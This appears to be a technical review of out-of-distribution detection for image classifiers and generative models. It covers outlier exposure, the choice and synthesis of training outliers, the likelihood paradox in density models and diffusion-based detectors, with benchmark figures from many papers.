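Detection needs only a ranking, but people also read a classifier's confidence as a probability. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The usual fix for an overconfident classifier is temperature tuning, which divides all the logits by a constant chosen on held-out data. Researchers had normally checked the resulting calibration only on ID inputs.

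Hendrycks and colleagues added OOD inputs to the check and counted every answer on them as wrong. Confidence on an outlier should then be zero, but the top probability among $k$ classes can never fall below $1/k$. They therefore rescaled it:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{p_{\max} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

With ten classes, a top probability of 10% becomes a confidence of zero, and 55% becomes 50%. Adding outlier exposure to temperature tuning reduced the root-mean-square calibration error, which measures the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, from 19.4% to 9.3% on CIFAR-10. It also reduced the error on the other three image datasets tested.

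Some improvement is almost guaranteed here, since OE trains the network to do what scores well on the revised check. The low confidence also carried over to outliers from other sources, which is the more useful finding. The error also depends on the share of inputs that are outliers, so a system that rarely encounters outliers would gain less.

### What the penalty teaches a classifier

The 2018 paper is mostly experimental. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what a classifier would learn from this loss if it could minimise it perfectly. For any given input, the ordinary term pulls the prediction towards the true class and the outlier term pulls it towards an even spread. The best compromise is a weighted average:

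$$q_y(x) = p(\text{in}\mid x)\; p(y \mid x, \text{in}) + \frac{1}{k}\big(1 - p(\text{in}\mid x)\big)$$

Here $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ came from the normal data rather than the training outliers, and $p(y\mid x,\text{in})$ is the probability of class $y$ given that $x$ came from the normal data. The weight $\lambda$ acts as the assumed ratio of outliers to normal inputs.

If a picture is equally likely to be normal or an outlier, and would have a 90% chance of being a cat if it were normal, the ideal classifier with ten classes gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%. A picture that is certainly normal but equally likely to be a cat or a dog also has a top probability of 50%. A low MSP after OE can therefore result from uncertainty about whether the input is an outlier or about which class it belongs to, and the score alone can't distinguish the two.

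If this account is right, training a network to answer the two questions separately should work about as well as OE. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave a classifier one extra output to distinguish normal images from outliers and trained the two jointly. For CIFAR-10, the average share of outliers missed (FPR95) was 53.0% for an ordinary classifier, 15.2% for OE and 16.0% for the joint network when its two answers were multiplied. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 67.6%, 35.0% and 33.0%.

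One side result suggests that outliers can change a network's internal features as well as its final probabilities. In the joint network, the outlier images trained only the extra output, and no penalty acted directly on the classifier's confidence. Yet the classifier's MSP alone missed 29.3% of outliers on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.0% for the ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100 there was almost no such effect.

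These tests also confirm the weakness on similar images. OE only reduced the share of CIFAR-100 images that a CIFAR-10 classifier failed to flag from 60.4% to 54.1%. When a CIFAR-100 classifier was tested on CIFAR-10 images, the share rose from 80.6% to 84.6%.

### Why the effect carries over to new anomalies

The formula does not guarantee that the network will detect anomalies unlike the training outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the method generalises because the network learns heuristics for telling normal inputs from anomalies, and a more conservative concept of a normal input. A network trained only to tell a 3 from an 8 can ignore everything else about an image. If it must also separate digits from thousands of other things, it needs features that identify an image as a digit, and many kinds of image outside the outlier set may lack those features.

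The paper's best evidence that test anomalies need not look like the training outliers comes from its house-number classifier. The training outliers were natural photographs, but OE also improved the classifier's detection of emojis, which are neither photographs nor digits. In a preliminary experiment with handwritten digits, training on the same photographs raised AUPR from 94.2% to 97.0%. Digits are an easy case, however. The house-number classifier's average FPR95 was only 6.3% before OE, which left little room for improvement.

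The effect is much less reliable in the opposite direction. Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as its only outliers. AUROC rose from 46.6% to 99.9% on house numbers but fell from 40.7% to 34.8% on photographs of scenes. A house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers reached 99.9% or higher on every test set, including three it had not trained against. House numbers differ from photographs in so many simple ways that a network can learn to recognise them without learning much about what makes an animal or vehicle picture normal. Detecting new kinds of outlier seems to depend largely on the breadth of the outlier collection used in training.

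Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found the same dependence in a two-dimensional example where the normal data formed two clusters. When the training outliers lay close around the clusters, the network was still highly confident about many points further away, as one would expect from the theorem of Hein and colleagues. When the outliers came from the whole region used in the test, the confidence penalty worked well. Vernekar and colleagues conclude that OE is feasible only where a finite sample can roughly represent everything that might turn up.

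### Later tests and costs

*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison between OE and MSP on OpenOOD v1.5 with newer outlier sets. In this table, FPR95 is again the share of outliers missed.

| Training data | Near-OOD, MSP | Near-OOD, OE | Far-OOD, MSP | Far-OOD, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.2% | 19.8% | 31.7% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.8% | 30.7% | 58.7% | 54.8% |
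| ImageNet-200 | 54.8% | 52.6% | 35.4% | 35.2% |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are as impressive as in 2018, but they almost disappear on ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes with larger and more varied pictures. The near-OOD results for the two CIFAR sets probably overstate how well the method works, because one of the two near-OOD test sets was Tiny ImageNet and the training outliers were other classes from the same collection.

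Wan and colleagues blame part of the shortfall on the uniform target. A school bus is more like a truck than a cat, and training a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks to treat all three as equally likely discards that information. They instead soften the network's own prediction on each outlier and use the result as the target. This lowered the far-OOD figure for CIFAR-100 from 54.8% to about 46%, but the ImageNet-200 figures fell by only about two points, so the uniform target cannot be the main reason for the weak results there. Later methods still start from the basic objective. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides these methods into those that change the outliers and those that change the penalty, and its own method changes the penalty.

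A more serious objection is that a network trained to give uncertain predictions on a wide range of images may become worse at classifying familiar objects that look different, such as a blurred or darkened dog. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with OE and one without. OE improved detection on most test sets with new classes, though not on handwritten digits. It reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images with this kind of change in appearance, called covariate shift.

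The same comparison also found a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which is harder to reconcile with other results. Wan and colleagues measured a drop of only 0.4 points with the same kind of network and outliers, and Bitterwolf and colleagues measured a drop of 0.1 points with a different network and outlier set. However, neither group's main tests measured accuracy under covariate shift, and the standard detection scores would not show a loss of that accuracy.

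## Which outliers does the training need, and how many?

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues tried several sources of training outliers and found that the choice mattered a great deal. The easiest source was normal images with added noise, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new anomalies.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the method of Lee and colleagues, which makes outliers with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained to fool a second network. For CIFAR-10, training the classifier on the GAN's images raised FPR95, here the share of normal images wrongly flagged, from 32.3% to 37.3%, although AUROC rose slightly. Fine-tuning the same classifier on real photographs then cut FPR95 to 11.8%. For CIFAR-100, the GAN images barely changed FPR95 (from 66.6% to 66.2%), and real photographs cut it to 49.0%. The comparison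 may be unfair to the GAN method, because Hendrycks and colleagues used its default settings throughout, while Lee and colleagues had tuned it for each test set. It also reflects the image generators of 2018, which could not reliably produce larger pictures.

Among real images, variety mattered as well as number. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers had an average AUPR of 78.5%. Using 30 classes raised this to 85.1%, and adding more helped very little. Most of the paper's small-image experiments used about 800,000 outlier images, roughly 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images, and cutting this to 50,000 barely affected detection.

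Outliers also have to be similar enough to the normal data that the network can't separate them by a superficial cue. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when Hendrycks and colleagues processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the normal text. When they gave difficult outliers more weight, the network got better at detecting the hardest anomalies but slightly worse at detecting noise.

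### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

The dataset behind many of these results is no longer officially available. In June 2020 its creators, Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman, withdrew it and asked researchers to delete their copies. In a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), they said it contained "some derogatory terms as categories and offensive images". They had collected the pictures automatically, using nouns from the dictionary database WordNet as search terms. They concluded that checking the images manually could not guarantee that all the offensive material would be removed, because there were too many images and each was only 32 pixels wide. According to Lero, an Irish software research centre, the decision followed a study by its researcher Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu of the company UnifyID.

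Hendrycks and colleagues now offer a cleaned subset of 300,000 images from the withdrawn 80 Million Tiny Images collection. It excludes images from the CIFAR classes, images from two sets of scenes, and images with "divisive metadata". OpenOOD v1.5 takes its training outliers from ImageNet instead, although the CIFAR images in its tests also come from 80 Million Tiny Images. For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues took the 800 ImageNet classes outside Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes, leaving 597. For ImageNet-200, the outliers are the other 800 ImageNet classes.

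### How few outliers are enough?

If 50,000 outliers work almost as well as 800,000, even fewer might be enough. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, using a simpler setting with only one normal class. They trained a network on pictures of, say, airplanes and on random photographs that included none of the dataset's other classes, then tested whether it could tell new airplanes from those classes. They repeated the test with each class in turn as the normal one and averaged the results.

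Researchers had generally assumed that an ordinary two-class classifier would do badly at this, since no sample of outliers can represent everything that isn't an airplane. The classifier might learn a boundary that separates airplanes from the sample and leaves a large region of unfamiliar inputs on the airplane side. Specialised methods instead try to enclose the normal data. Ruff and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one such method, hypersphere classification, which calculates the probability that an input is normal as

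$$p(\text{normal}\mid x) = e^{-\lVert \phi(x)\rVert^2}$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of numbers that the network outputs for input $x$. The probability is 100% at the origin, 37% at a distance of 1 and 2% at a distance of 2. Training pulls normal images towards the origin and pushes outliers away, so the region that counts as normal in this output space is a ball.

The ordinary classifier did slightly better, with an AUROC of 97.7% on 30 ImageNet classes, compared with 97.3% for the hypersphere method and 85.7% for the best earlier method in the comparison. It needed only 64 random outliers to beat that earlier method. On CIFAR-10, 128 outliers were enough to compete with the best methods that used no outliers.

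In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to more datasets and a stronger competing method. The table gives AUROC, and its last column shows results with CLIP, a large pretrained model. For the last three datasets, the only method they ran without outliers was Deep SVDD, an older relative of the hypersphere method.

| Normal data | Best method without outliers | Hypersphere with outliers | Ordinary classifier with outliers | CLIP, no training |
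|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 98.5% |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 91.6% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| CUB (bird species) | 59.0% | 83.2% | 84.1% | 97.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 56.8% | 72.7% | 73.3% | 90.2% |
| MNIST (digits) | 97.6% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 59.0% |

On the ImageNet classes, the classifier now needed about 256 outliers to beat the best earlier method, because that method scored 91.6% instead of 85.7%. The hypersphere method was better with fewer than about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and fewer than about 32 on ImageNet.

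Liznerski and colleagues then reduced the number of outliers to one per class. With the best outlier for each class, the hypersphere method averaged 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes and the ordinary classifier 75.5%. A search algorithm chose these outliers by their scores on the test itself, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to what an operator could expect. With the worst outliers, the classifier fell to 26.3%, far below guessing.

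In the zero-outlier setting, Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text on 400 million captioned images. They compared each test picture with two phrases, such as "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of something". If the similarities are 0.25 and 0.22, the method multiplies both by 100 and applies a softmax, which gives "something" a probability of about 5%, and this is the anomaly score. The method needs no training images for the task, but CLIP's own training data may well have included the kinds of object that count as anomalies in the test. Liznerski and colleagues acknowledge this problem but cite evidence that removing such overlaps has little effect on CLIP's average performance. The method also did poorly on handwritten digits, at 59.0%.

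The reason so few photographs are enough is less clear. Ruff and colleagues suggest that a natural image contains useful information at many scales, from fine texture to overall layout, so each outlier provides many examples of what is abnormal. When they blurred 64 training outliers to remove fine detail, detection quickly got worse. This fits their explanation, but blurring also gives the network an easy way to recognise the training outliers, much as noise did in 2018.

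### The 56.1% result

These findings seem to contradict the 2019 paper on rotation prediction, in which Hendrycks, Mazeika and two colleagues reported that a classifier trained with outliers had an AUROC of only 56.1% on the same 30 ImageNet classes. That classifier used the focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that gives more weight to examples the network classifies poorly. Ruff and colleagues repeated the test with the same loss and the same source of outliers, and got 97.5%. On CIFAR-10, they got 95.8%, compared with 87.3% in the 2019 paper.

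They could not find the cause because the code for the 2019 experiment was not public. Changing the focal loss's main setting made little difference. They suggest that the earlier experiment may not have balanced the numbers of normal images and outliers in each training batch. The 56.1% probably reflects a problem with that experiment's training, so it is weak evidence against using an ordinary classifier.

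### Where random photographs fail

Random photographs are much less useful as training outliers when the anomalies are subtle. In MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of manufactured items, the normal images might show intact screws and the anomalies damaged ones. With the whole outlier collection, the hypersphere method reached an AUROC of about 70% and the ordinary classifier 66%, while the best specialised method scored about 99%. Adding more outliers hardly helped, because a network can learn to tell screws from cats and trucks without learning anything about scratches. Several successful methods for detecting factory defects instead train on artificial outliers made to resemble defects.

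Detection is also harder when the normal data is varied. When Liznerski and colleagues reversed their test, treating one class as the anomaly and all the others as normal, both methods needed more outliers and did slightly worse even with the full collection. This may explain part of the difference from the 2018 results on variety. With a single normal class, outliers from just one CIFAR-100 class often sufficed. For example, a network trained to separate automobiles from beavers was competitive at detecting images of things other than automobiles.

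Training with outliers is harder still on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. According to the *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich could not get outlier exposure to work on it at the usual image size. Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier training on the full ImageNet. They had trouble finding outliers that did not overlap with the test sets, and knew of no such method that had succeeded at that scale.

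### Mining and mixing

Later researchers have tried to get more from each outlier. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, argue that most random outliers are so easy to detect that the network learns little from them. At the start of each pass through the training data, their method scores 400,000 random outliers with the current network and ranks them by how normal they look. It then skips the most normal-looking images, 50,000 for CIFAR-10 and 200,000 for CIFAR-100, and trains on the next 100,000. Chen and colleagues chose these cut-offs on separate validation images, so the most normal-looking outliers, which are the hardest to detect, were apparently not the most useful.

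ATOM missed 1.7% of outliers on CIFAR-10 and 32.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.7% and 49.2% for ordinary outlier exposure. ATOM also trains on outliers with small changes meant to mislead the detector. A version without this step did about as well on unaltered images but worse under attack. When Chen and colleagues altered the test outliers to evade each detector, ordinary outlier exposure missed 99.9% of them on CIFAR-10 and ATOM missed 20.6%.

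Always picking outliers near the current boundary risks missing useful ones elsewhere if that boundary is wrong. In *POEM*, Ming, Fan and Li (2022) therefore keep a range of plausible boundaries between normal images and outliers, draw one at random for each pass, and train on the outliers closest to it. They report that the resulting detector missed 42% fewer outliers on CIFAR-10 and 24% fewer on CIFAR-100 than one trained on outliers chosen without the random draws.

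MixOE, a method for classes that differ only in fine detail, blends normal images with outliers. The target for each blend mixes the true label with equal probabilities for all classes. With ten classes, a picture that is 70% dog and 30% outlier has a target of 73% for "dog" and 3% for each other class, so the network learns to become less confident as the outlier's share grows. MixOE barely improved outlier detection for a general classifier in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 88.7%, against 88.0% for MSP and 94.8% for ordinary outlier exposure.

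### Making outliers

All these methods need a collection of real outliers. Others create outliers from the normal data by sampling in feature space, the space of a network's internal features. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of each class, then draws points that are improbable under it. The network trains on these points directly, without turning them into images. A later method, NPOS, doesn't assume that the features follow a bell shape. According to *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), NPOS generates candidate points and rejects unsuitable ones. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a different sampling technique to get more varied points, and describes variety as a key remaining difficulty.

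These methods had mixed results in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. On CIFAR-10, VOS had a near-OOD AUROC of 87.7%, slightly below MSP's. On ImageNet-200, NPOS did better than outlier exposure with real images on far-OOD data (94.5% against 89.0%) but worse on near-OOD data (79.4% against 84.8%).

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, can turn such points into realistic images. Dream-OOD, described in the thesis *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), works in three steps:

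1. It learns a feature space that links the normal images to the names of their classes.
2. It samples points in the regions of this space where normal images are rare.
3. It gives these points to a diffusion model, which decodes them into pictures.

People can then look at the outliers, which they cannot do with VOS. *GOOD* (2025) instead adjusts each image during generation. At each step, it uses an existing classifier to measure how unusual the unfinished image is, then changes the image slightly to make it more unusual.

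*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) adds synthetic outliers to the training data of a system that locates objects in street scenes. The system's performance depended more on how well the synthetic objects were annotated than on how many there were.

For text, a language model can write the outliers. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) did this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* for tasks such as detecting toxic comments and classifying sentiment. Across nine pairs of normal and OOD datasets, they report far fewer false positives than with earlier methods, and none in some cases. *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to networks of linked documents, but it prompts the language model for examples of each unknown class by name. Knowing those names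 in advance is an advantage that the 2018 experiments deliberately ruled out.

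## Why not flag inputs that a generative model finds improbable?

Another approach to detection fits a probability density $p(x)$ to the normal data and flags any input where the density is low. It needs neither outliers nor class labels. Bishop proposed this check for neural networks in 1994, in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. The density depends on the whole input, including details that a classifier can ignore.

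By 2018, several kinds of generative model could compute or approximate such a density for images. PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities together. Flow models such as Glow use an invertible function $f$ to turn an image into a list of numbers that should follow a standard Gaussian distribution $p_Z$. The density of the image is then

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

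where the last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. Researchers call $\log p(x)$ the log-likelihood. They often report it in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of values in the image. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Fewer bits mean a more probable image.

### House numbers score as more normal than photographs

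In 2018, three groups reported that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs give higher likelihoods to house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. In the outlier exposure paper, Hendrycks and colleagues used the bits per pixel from PixelCNN++ as an anomaly score and got an AUROC of 15.8% for house numbers, far worse than guessing. Choi, Jang and Alemi found the same reversal with Glow in *WAIC, but Why?* (2018).

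*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) is the most detailed study of this effect. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.39 for house numbers, so it gave the house numbers a higher likelihood, by about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of generative model, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, showed the same reversal. So did a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits (2.96 bits per dimension for clothing against 1.83 for digits). However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood.

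The gap was there throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models barely changed it, so better training was not an obvious fix. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

### Outlier exposure for density models

Hendrycks and colleagues corrected the ordering by fine-tuning PixelCNN++ on outliers for two epochs. A density model has no class probabilities to even out, so they used a margin ranking loss on pairs of images, one normal and one outlier:

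$$\max\{0,\ \text{num\_pixels} + \text{nll}(x_{\text{in}}) - \text{nll}(x_{\text{out}})\}$$

Here nll is the negative log-likelihood. The loss is zero once the outlier's nll exceeds the normal image's by at least one unit per pixel. Until then, training lowers the outlier's likelihood relative to the normal image's.

The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. The last column shows the ordinary softmax classifier from the same paper, without outlier exposure.

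| Test anomalies | PixelCNN++ | PixelCNN++ with outlier exposure | Softmax classifier (MSP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 15.8% | 75.8% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.4% | 68.5% | 87.9% |
| Textures | 69.4% | 88.8% | 88.4% |
| Places365 scenes | 74.8% | 89.3% | 87.8% |
| Mean of all eight test sets | 65.8% | 83.7% | 89.3% |

Outlier exposure improved the density model a great deal, but the model was still worse on average than a classifier that had never trained on outliers. At the threshold that caught 95% of the house numbers, it still flagged 87% of normal photographs.

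The language models in the paper had no such reversal even before outlier exposure. Hendrycks and colleagues trained them on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and tested them on emails, reviews, weblogs and other web text. The anomaly score was the number of bits per word or character, which is equivalent to perplexity. Outlier exposure used the same penalty as for classifiers, applied to each word or character the models predicted in Wikipedia text. It raised AUROC from 81.2% to 99.2% for the word-level model and from 77.5% to 86.3% for the character-level one.

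### The densest point is not a typical one

High density and high probability are different things, and in many dimensions they come apart. Take a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR image. Its log density at a point $x$ is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$$

A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of the squares of 3,072 random numbers, and each square averages 1. The squared distance is therefore close to 3,072, and the distance is close to $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55.4. Nearly all samples fall within a unit or two of that distance. Yet the log density is highest at the centre, where it exceeds the value for a typical sample by 3,072/2 = 1,536.

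Samples practically never fall near the centre because there is so little space there. The probability of a region is its density times its volume, and a ball of radius 55.4 has about $e^{12{,}333}$ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. This difference in volume far outweighs the centre's advantage in density, which is a factor of $e^{1{,}536}$. If the centre were a plain grey image, a detector that flagged only low densities would rate it the most normal image possible, even though the model would almost never generate it.

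A similar effect may explain the high likelihood of SVHN's house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN's pixel values have roughly the same averages as CIFAR-10's but vary less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. In the Gaussian example, outliers with 80% of the spread of normal samples would have a log density about 553 higher. For a simplified version of Glow, an approximate calculation predicts that SVHN will have a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 whatever the model's parameters. Moving images towards grey by reducing their contrast also raised their likelihood.

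Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from a more general formula. If a model has learned the normal distribution $P$ perfectly, its average log-likelihood on normal data exceeds its average on outliers from $Q$ by

$$D_{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

The first term measures how much $Q$ differs from $P$ and is never negative. $H$ is entropy, which measures how varied a distribution is. If the outliers are much less varied than the normal data, the total can be negative, and then even a perfect model gives the outliers a higher average log-likelihood than the normal data. Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding random noise to SVHN images. With noise of only about 1% of the pixel range, a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 detected the SVHN images almost perfectly.

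The Gaussian example probably doesn't describe real models exactly. If Glow worked as intended, it would map CIFAR-10 images to a distance of about 55.4 from the centre. Choi and colleagues measured average distances between 42 and 54 for CIFAR-10, SVHN and the celebrity-face dataset CelebA, so even the model's training images were closer to the centre on average than they should have been. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) also considers poor calibration as a rival explanation, and notes that some energy-based models, another type of generative model, do give these outliers lower likelihoods.

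### Density depends on how the data are described

The second problem is that density depends on the choice of coordinates, which a better model would not change. Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides that vary uniformly between 0 and 1 metre. The density over side length is 1 for every tile. The density over area is 5 for a tile with 10 cm sides and 0.56 for a tile with 90 cm sides, so the large tiles now look unusual even though the tiles are the same.

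In general, for an invertible change of coordinates $f$,

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that whether something is an anomaly should not depend on the choice of coordinates. They prove that, under mild conditions, some change of coordinates gives every point the same density, and others rank the points by density in almost any order. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives numerical examples in which a change of coordinates makes a search for low-density events fail.

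Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that engineers rarely choose coordinates to confuse a detector. But pixel values are themselves an arbitrary description that depends on the camera and later processing. In one of their examples, a few white pixels appear among many near-black ones. The white pixels all have nearly the same colour, while the black ones are spread over a range 1,000 times as large, so the two groups have equal density. A density threshold flags a particular dark grey and accepts the white pixels.

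One objection is that the distributions of photographs and house numbers do not overlap, so a perfect model of the photographs would give house numbers zero density and the 2018 failures must be estimation errors. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the images makes the two distributions overlap. Their argument shows that low density cannot define an anomaly without a further assumption about which coordinates, or which anomalies, matter, though it does not show that density always fails in practice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes a broader case against the common detectors.

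### Three repairs and their side effects

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) attributes the failure to background statistics, which can dominate an image's likelihood. As Salehi and colleagues explain, the method trains one model on the normal data and another on noisy copies of it. The noise damages the meaningful content more than the background, so subtracting the second log-likelihood from the first mostly cancels the background. This likelihood ratio also cancels the stretching factor in the formula above, which makes it independent of the coordinates. However, the method requires choosing a second model, and Le Lan and Dinh regard that choice as an explicit guess about what anomalies look like. Choosing the outliers for outlier exposure involves a similar guess.

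Complexity correction uses an ordinary file compressor in place of the second model. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) found that simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. Their score is the number of bits an image needs under the model minus the number it needs after compression, and a higher score means a more anomalous image. If a compressor needs 5.5 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 4 for a house number, the Glow figures above give scores of 3.46 − 5.5 = −2.04 and 2.39 − 4 = −1.61, so the house number now looks more anomalous.

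A typicality test flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), the score for a batch of $M$ inputs is

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right|$$

where $H$ is the model's entropy, estimated as the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. Repeated samples of held-out normal data set the threshold. The test detected several of the outlier sets that had defeated plain likelihood, but results for the same pair of datasets varied greatly between types of model. It can't detect outliers whose likelihoods happen to match those of normal data, and it also depends on the choice of coordinates.

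Kim and Yoon compared these repairs on ten pairs of datasets, using the same type of flow model and scoring one image at a time. The table gives AUROC for five of the pairs, with the normal data named first.

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CelebA, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | CelebA, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.6% | 1.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% | 97.9% |
| Likelihood ratio | 85.1% | 44.6% | 70.2% | 18.3% | 8.7% |
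| Complexity correction | 79.4% | 80.0% | 62.5% | 57.4% | 34.1% |
| Typicality | 88.7% | 94.9% | 36.3% | 60.8% | 96.9% |

All three methods fix the original failure, but each does worse than plain likelihood on at least one other dataset pair, so none is a safe choice for an operator who does not know which anomalies will arrive.

Kim and Yoon's own method scored between 92% and 100% on all ten pairs. It adds noise to each image before computing the likelihood, with more noise for images that a separate pretrained network scores as less similar to the normal data. That similarity score worked about as well by itself, and the method kept its accuracy even when the flow model received only the noise, without the image. Most of the method's accuracy on these tests therefore came from the pretrained network.

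Choi and colleagues instead trained five models and subtracted the variance of their log-likelihoods from the average, so that disagreement between the models lowered an input's score. By their own analysis this should not solve the typicality problem, and they called it puzzling that the method detected SVHN well. It apparently worked because the models' log-likelihoods varied more on SVHN's house numbers than on CIFAR-10 images. In a 2026 comparison over twelve pairs of datasets, the method averaged an AUROC of 69.8%, about the same as a typicality test at 70.1%.

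### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate much better images than the models of 2018, but their likelihoods have the same flaw. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained one on CIFAR-10 and found that it gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10. Some of the older fixes also work for diffusion models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) corrects for complexity, and *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports significant gains from a typicality test on single images.

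Ding and colleagues instead passed each image through a pretrained network and fitted the diffusion model to the resulting features. With ImageNet as the normal data and features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, likelihood had an average AUROC of 93.2%. A much simpler score, based on the distance to the nearest normal examples, reached 93.1%. With features from another network, MAE, the two scores fell to 63.8% and 66.6%. The choice of features affected the results far more than the choice between likelihood and distance.

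Other detectors use a diffusion model without its likelihood. The most common kind adds noise to an image, has the model remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show that this reconstruction error can also be lower for outliers than for normal images, because it measures how easy an image is to denoise. Suppose the normal data lie on two parallel sheets and the outliers lie midway between them. When the noise is heavy, the best guess for a noisy normal point is the average of the two sheets, which is where the outliers are, so the outliers have the smaller error.

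DUO combines reconstruction error with a second measurement, how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the noisy image. Javid and colleagues chose all its settings using normal data only. These are the average AUROCs in their comparison, which is also the source of the 2026 figures for disagreement and typicality above:

| Score | Mean AUROC over 12 pairs |
|---|---|
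| Diffusion likelihood | 58.4% |
| Reconstruction error (DDPM-OOD) | 81.7% |
| EigenScore, the best earlier method | 83.8% |
| DUO | 89.7% |

DUO detects house numbers with an AUROC of 98.6% when CIFAR-10 is the normal data, so the best methods of this kind now avoid the 2018 failure. Detection is still difficult when the outliers resemble the normal data. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, DUO scores 87.6%, almost the same as the softmax classifier in the outlier exposure paper, which scores 87.9%. With the two datasets reversed, DUO scores 65.7% and the classifier scores 75.4%. DUO is therefore most useful where there are no class labels to train a classifier but enough normal data to train a diffusion model.

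## Can a network learn what is normal by predicting rotations?

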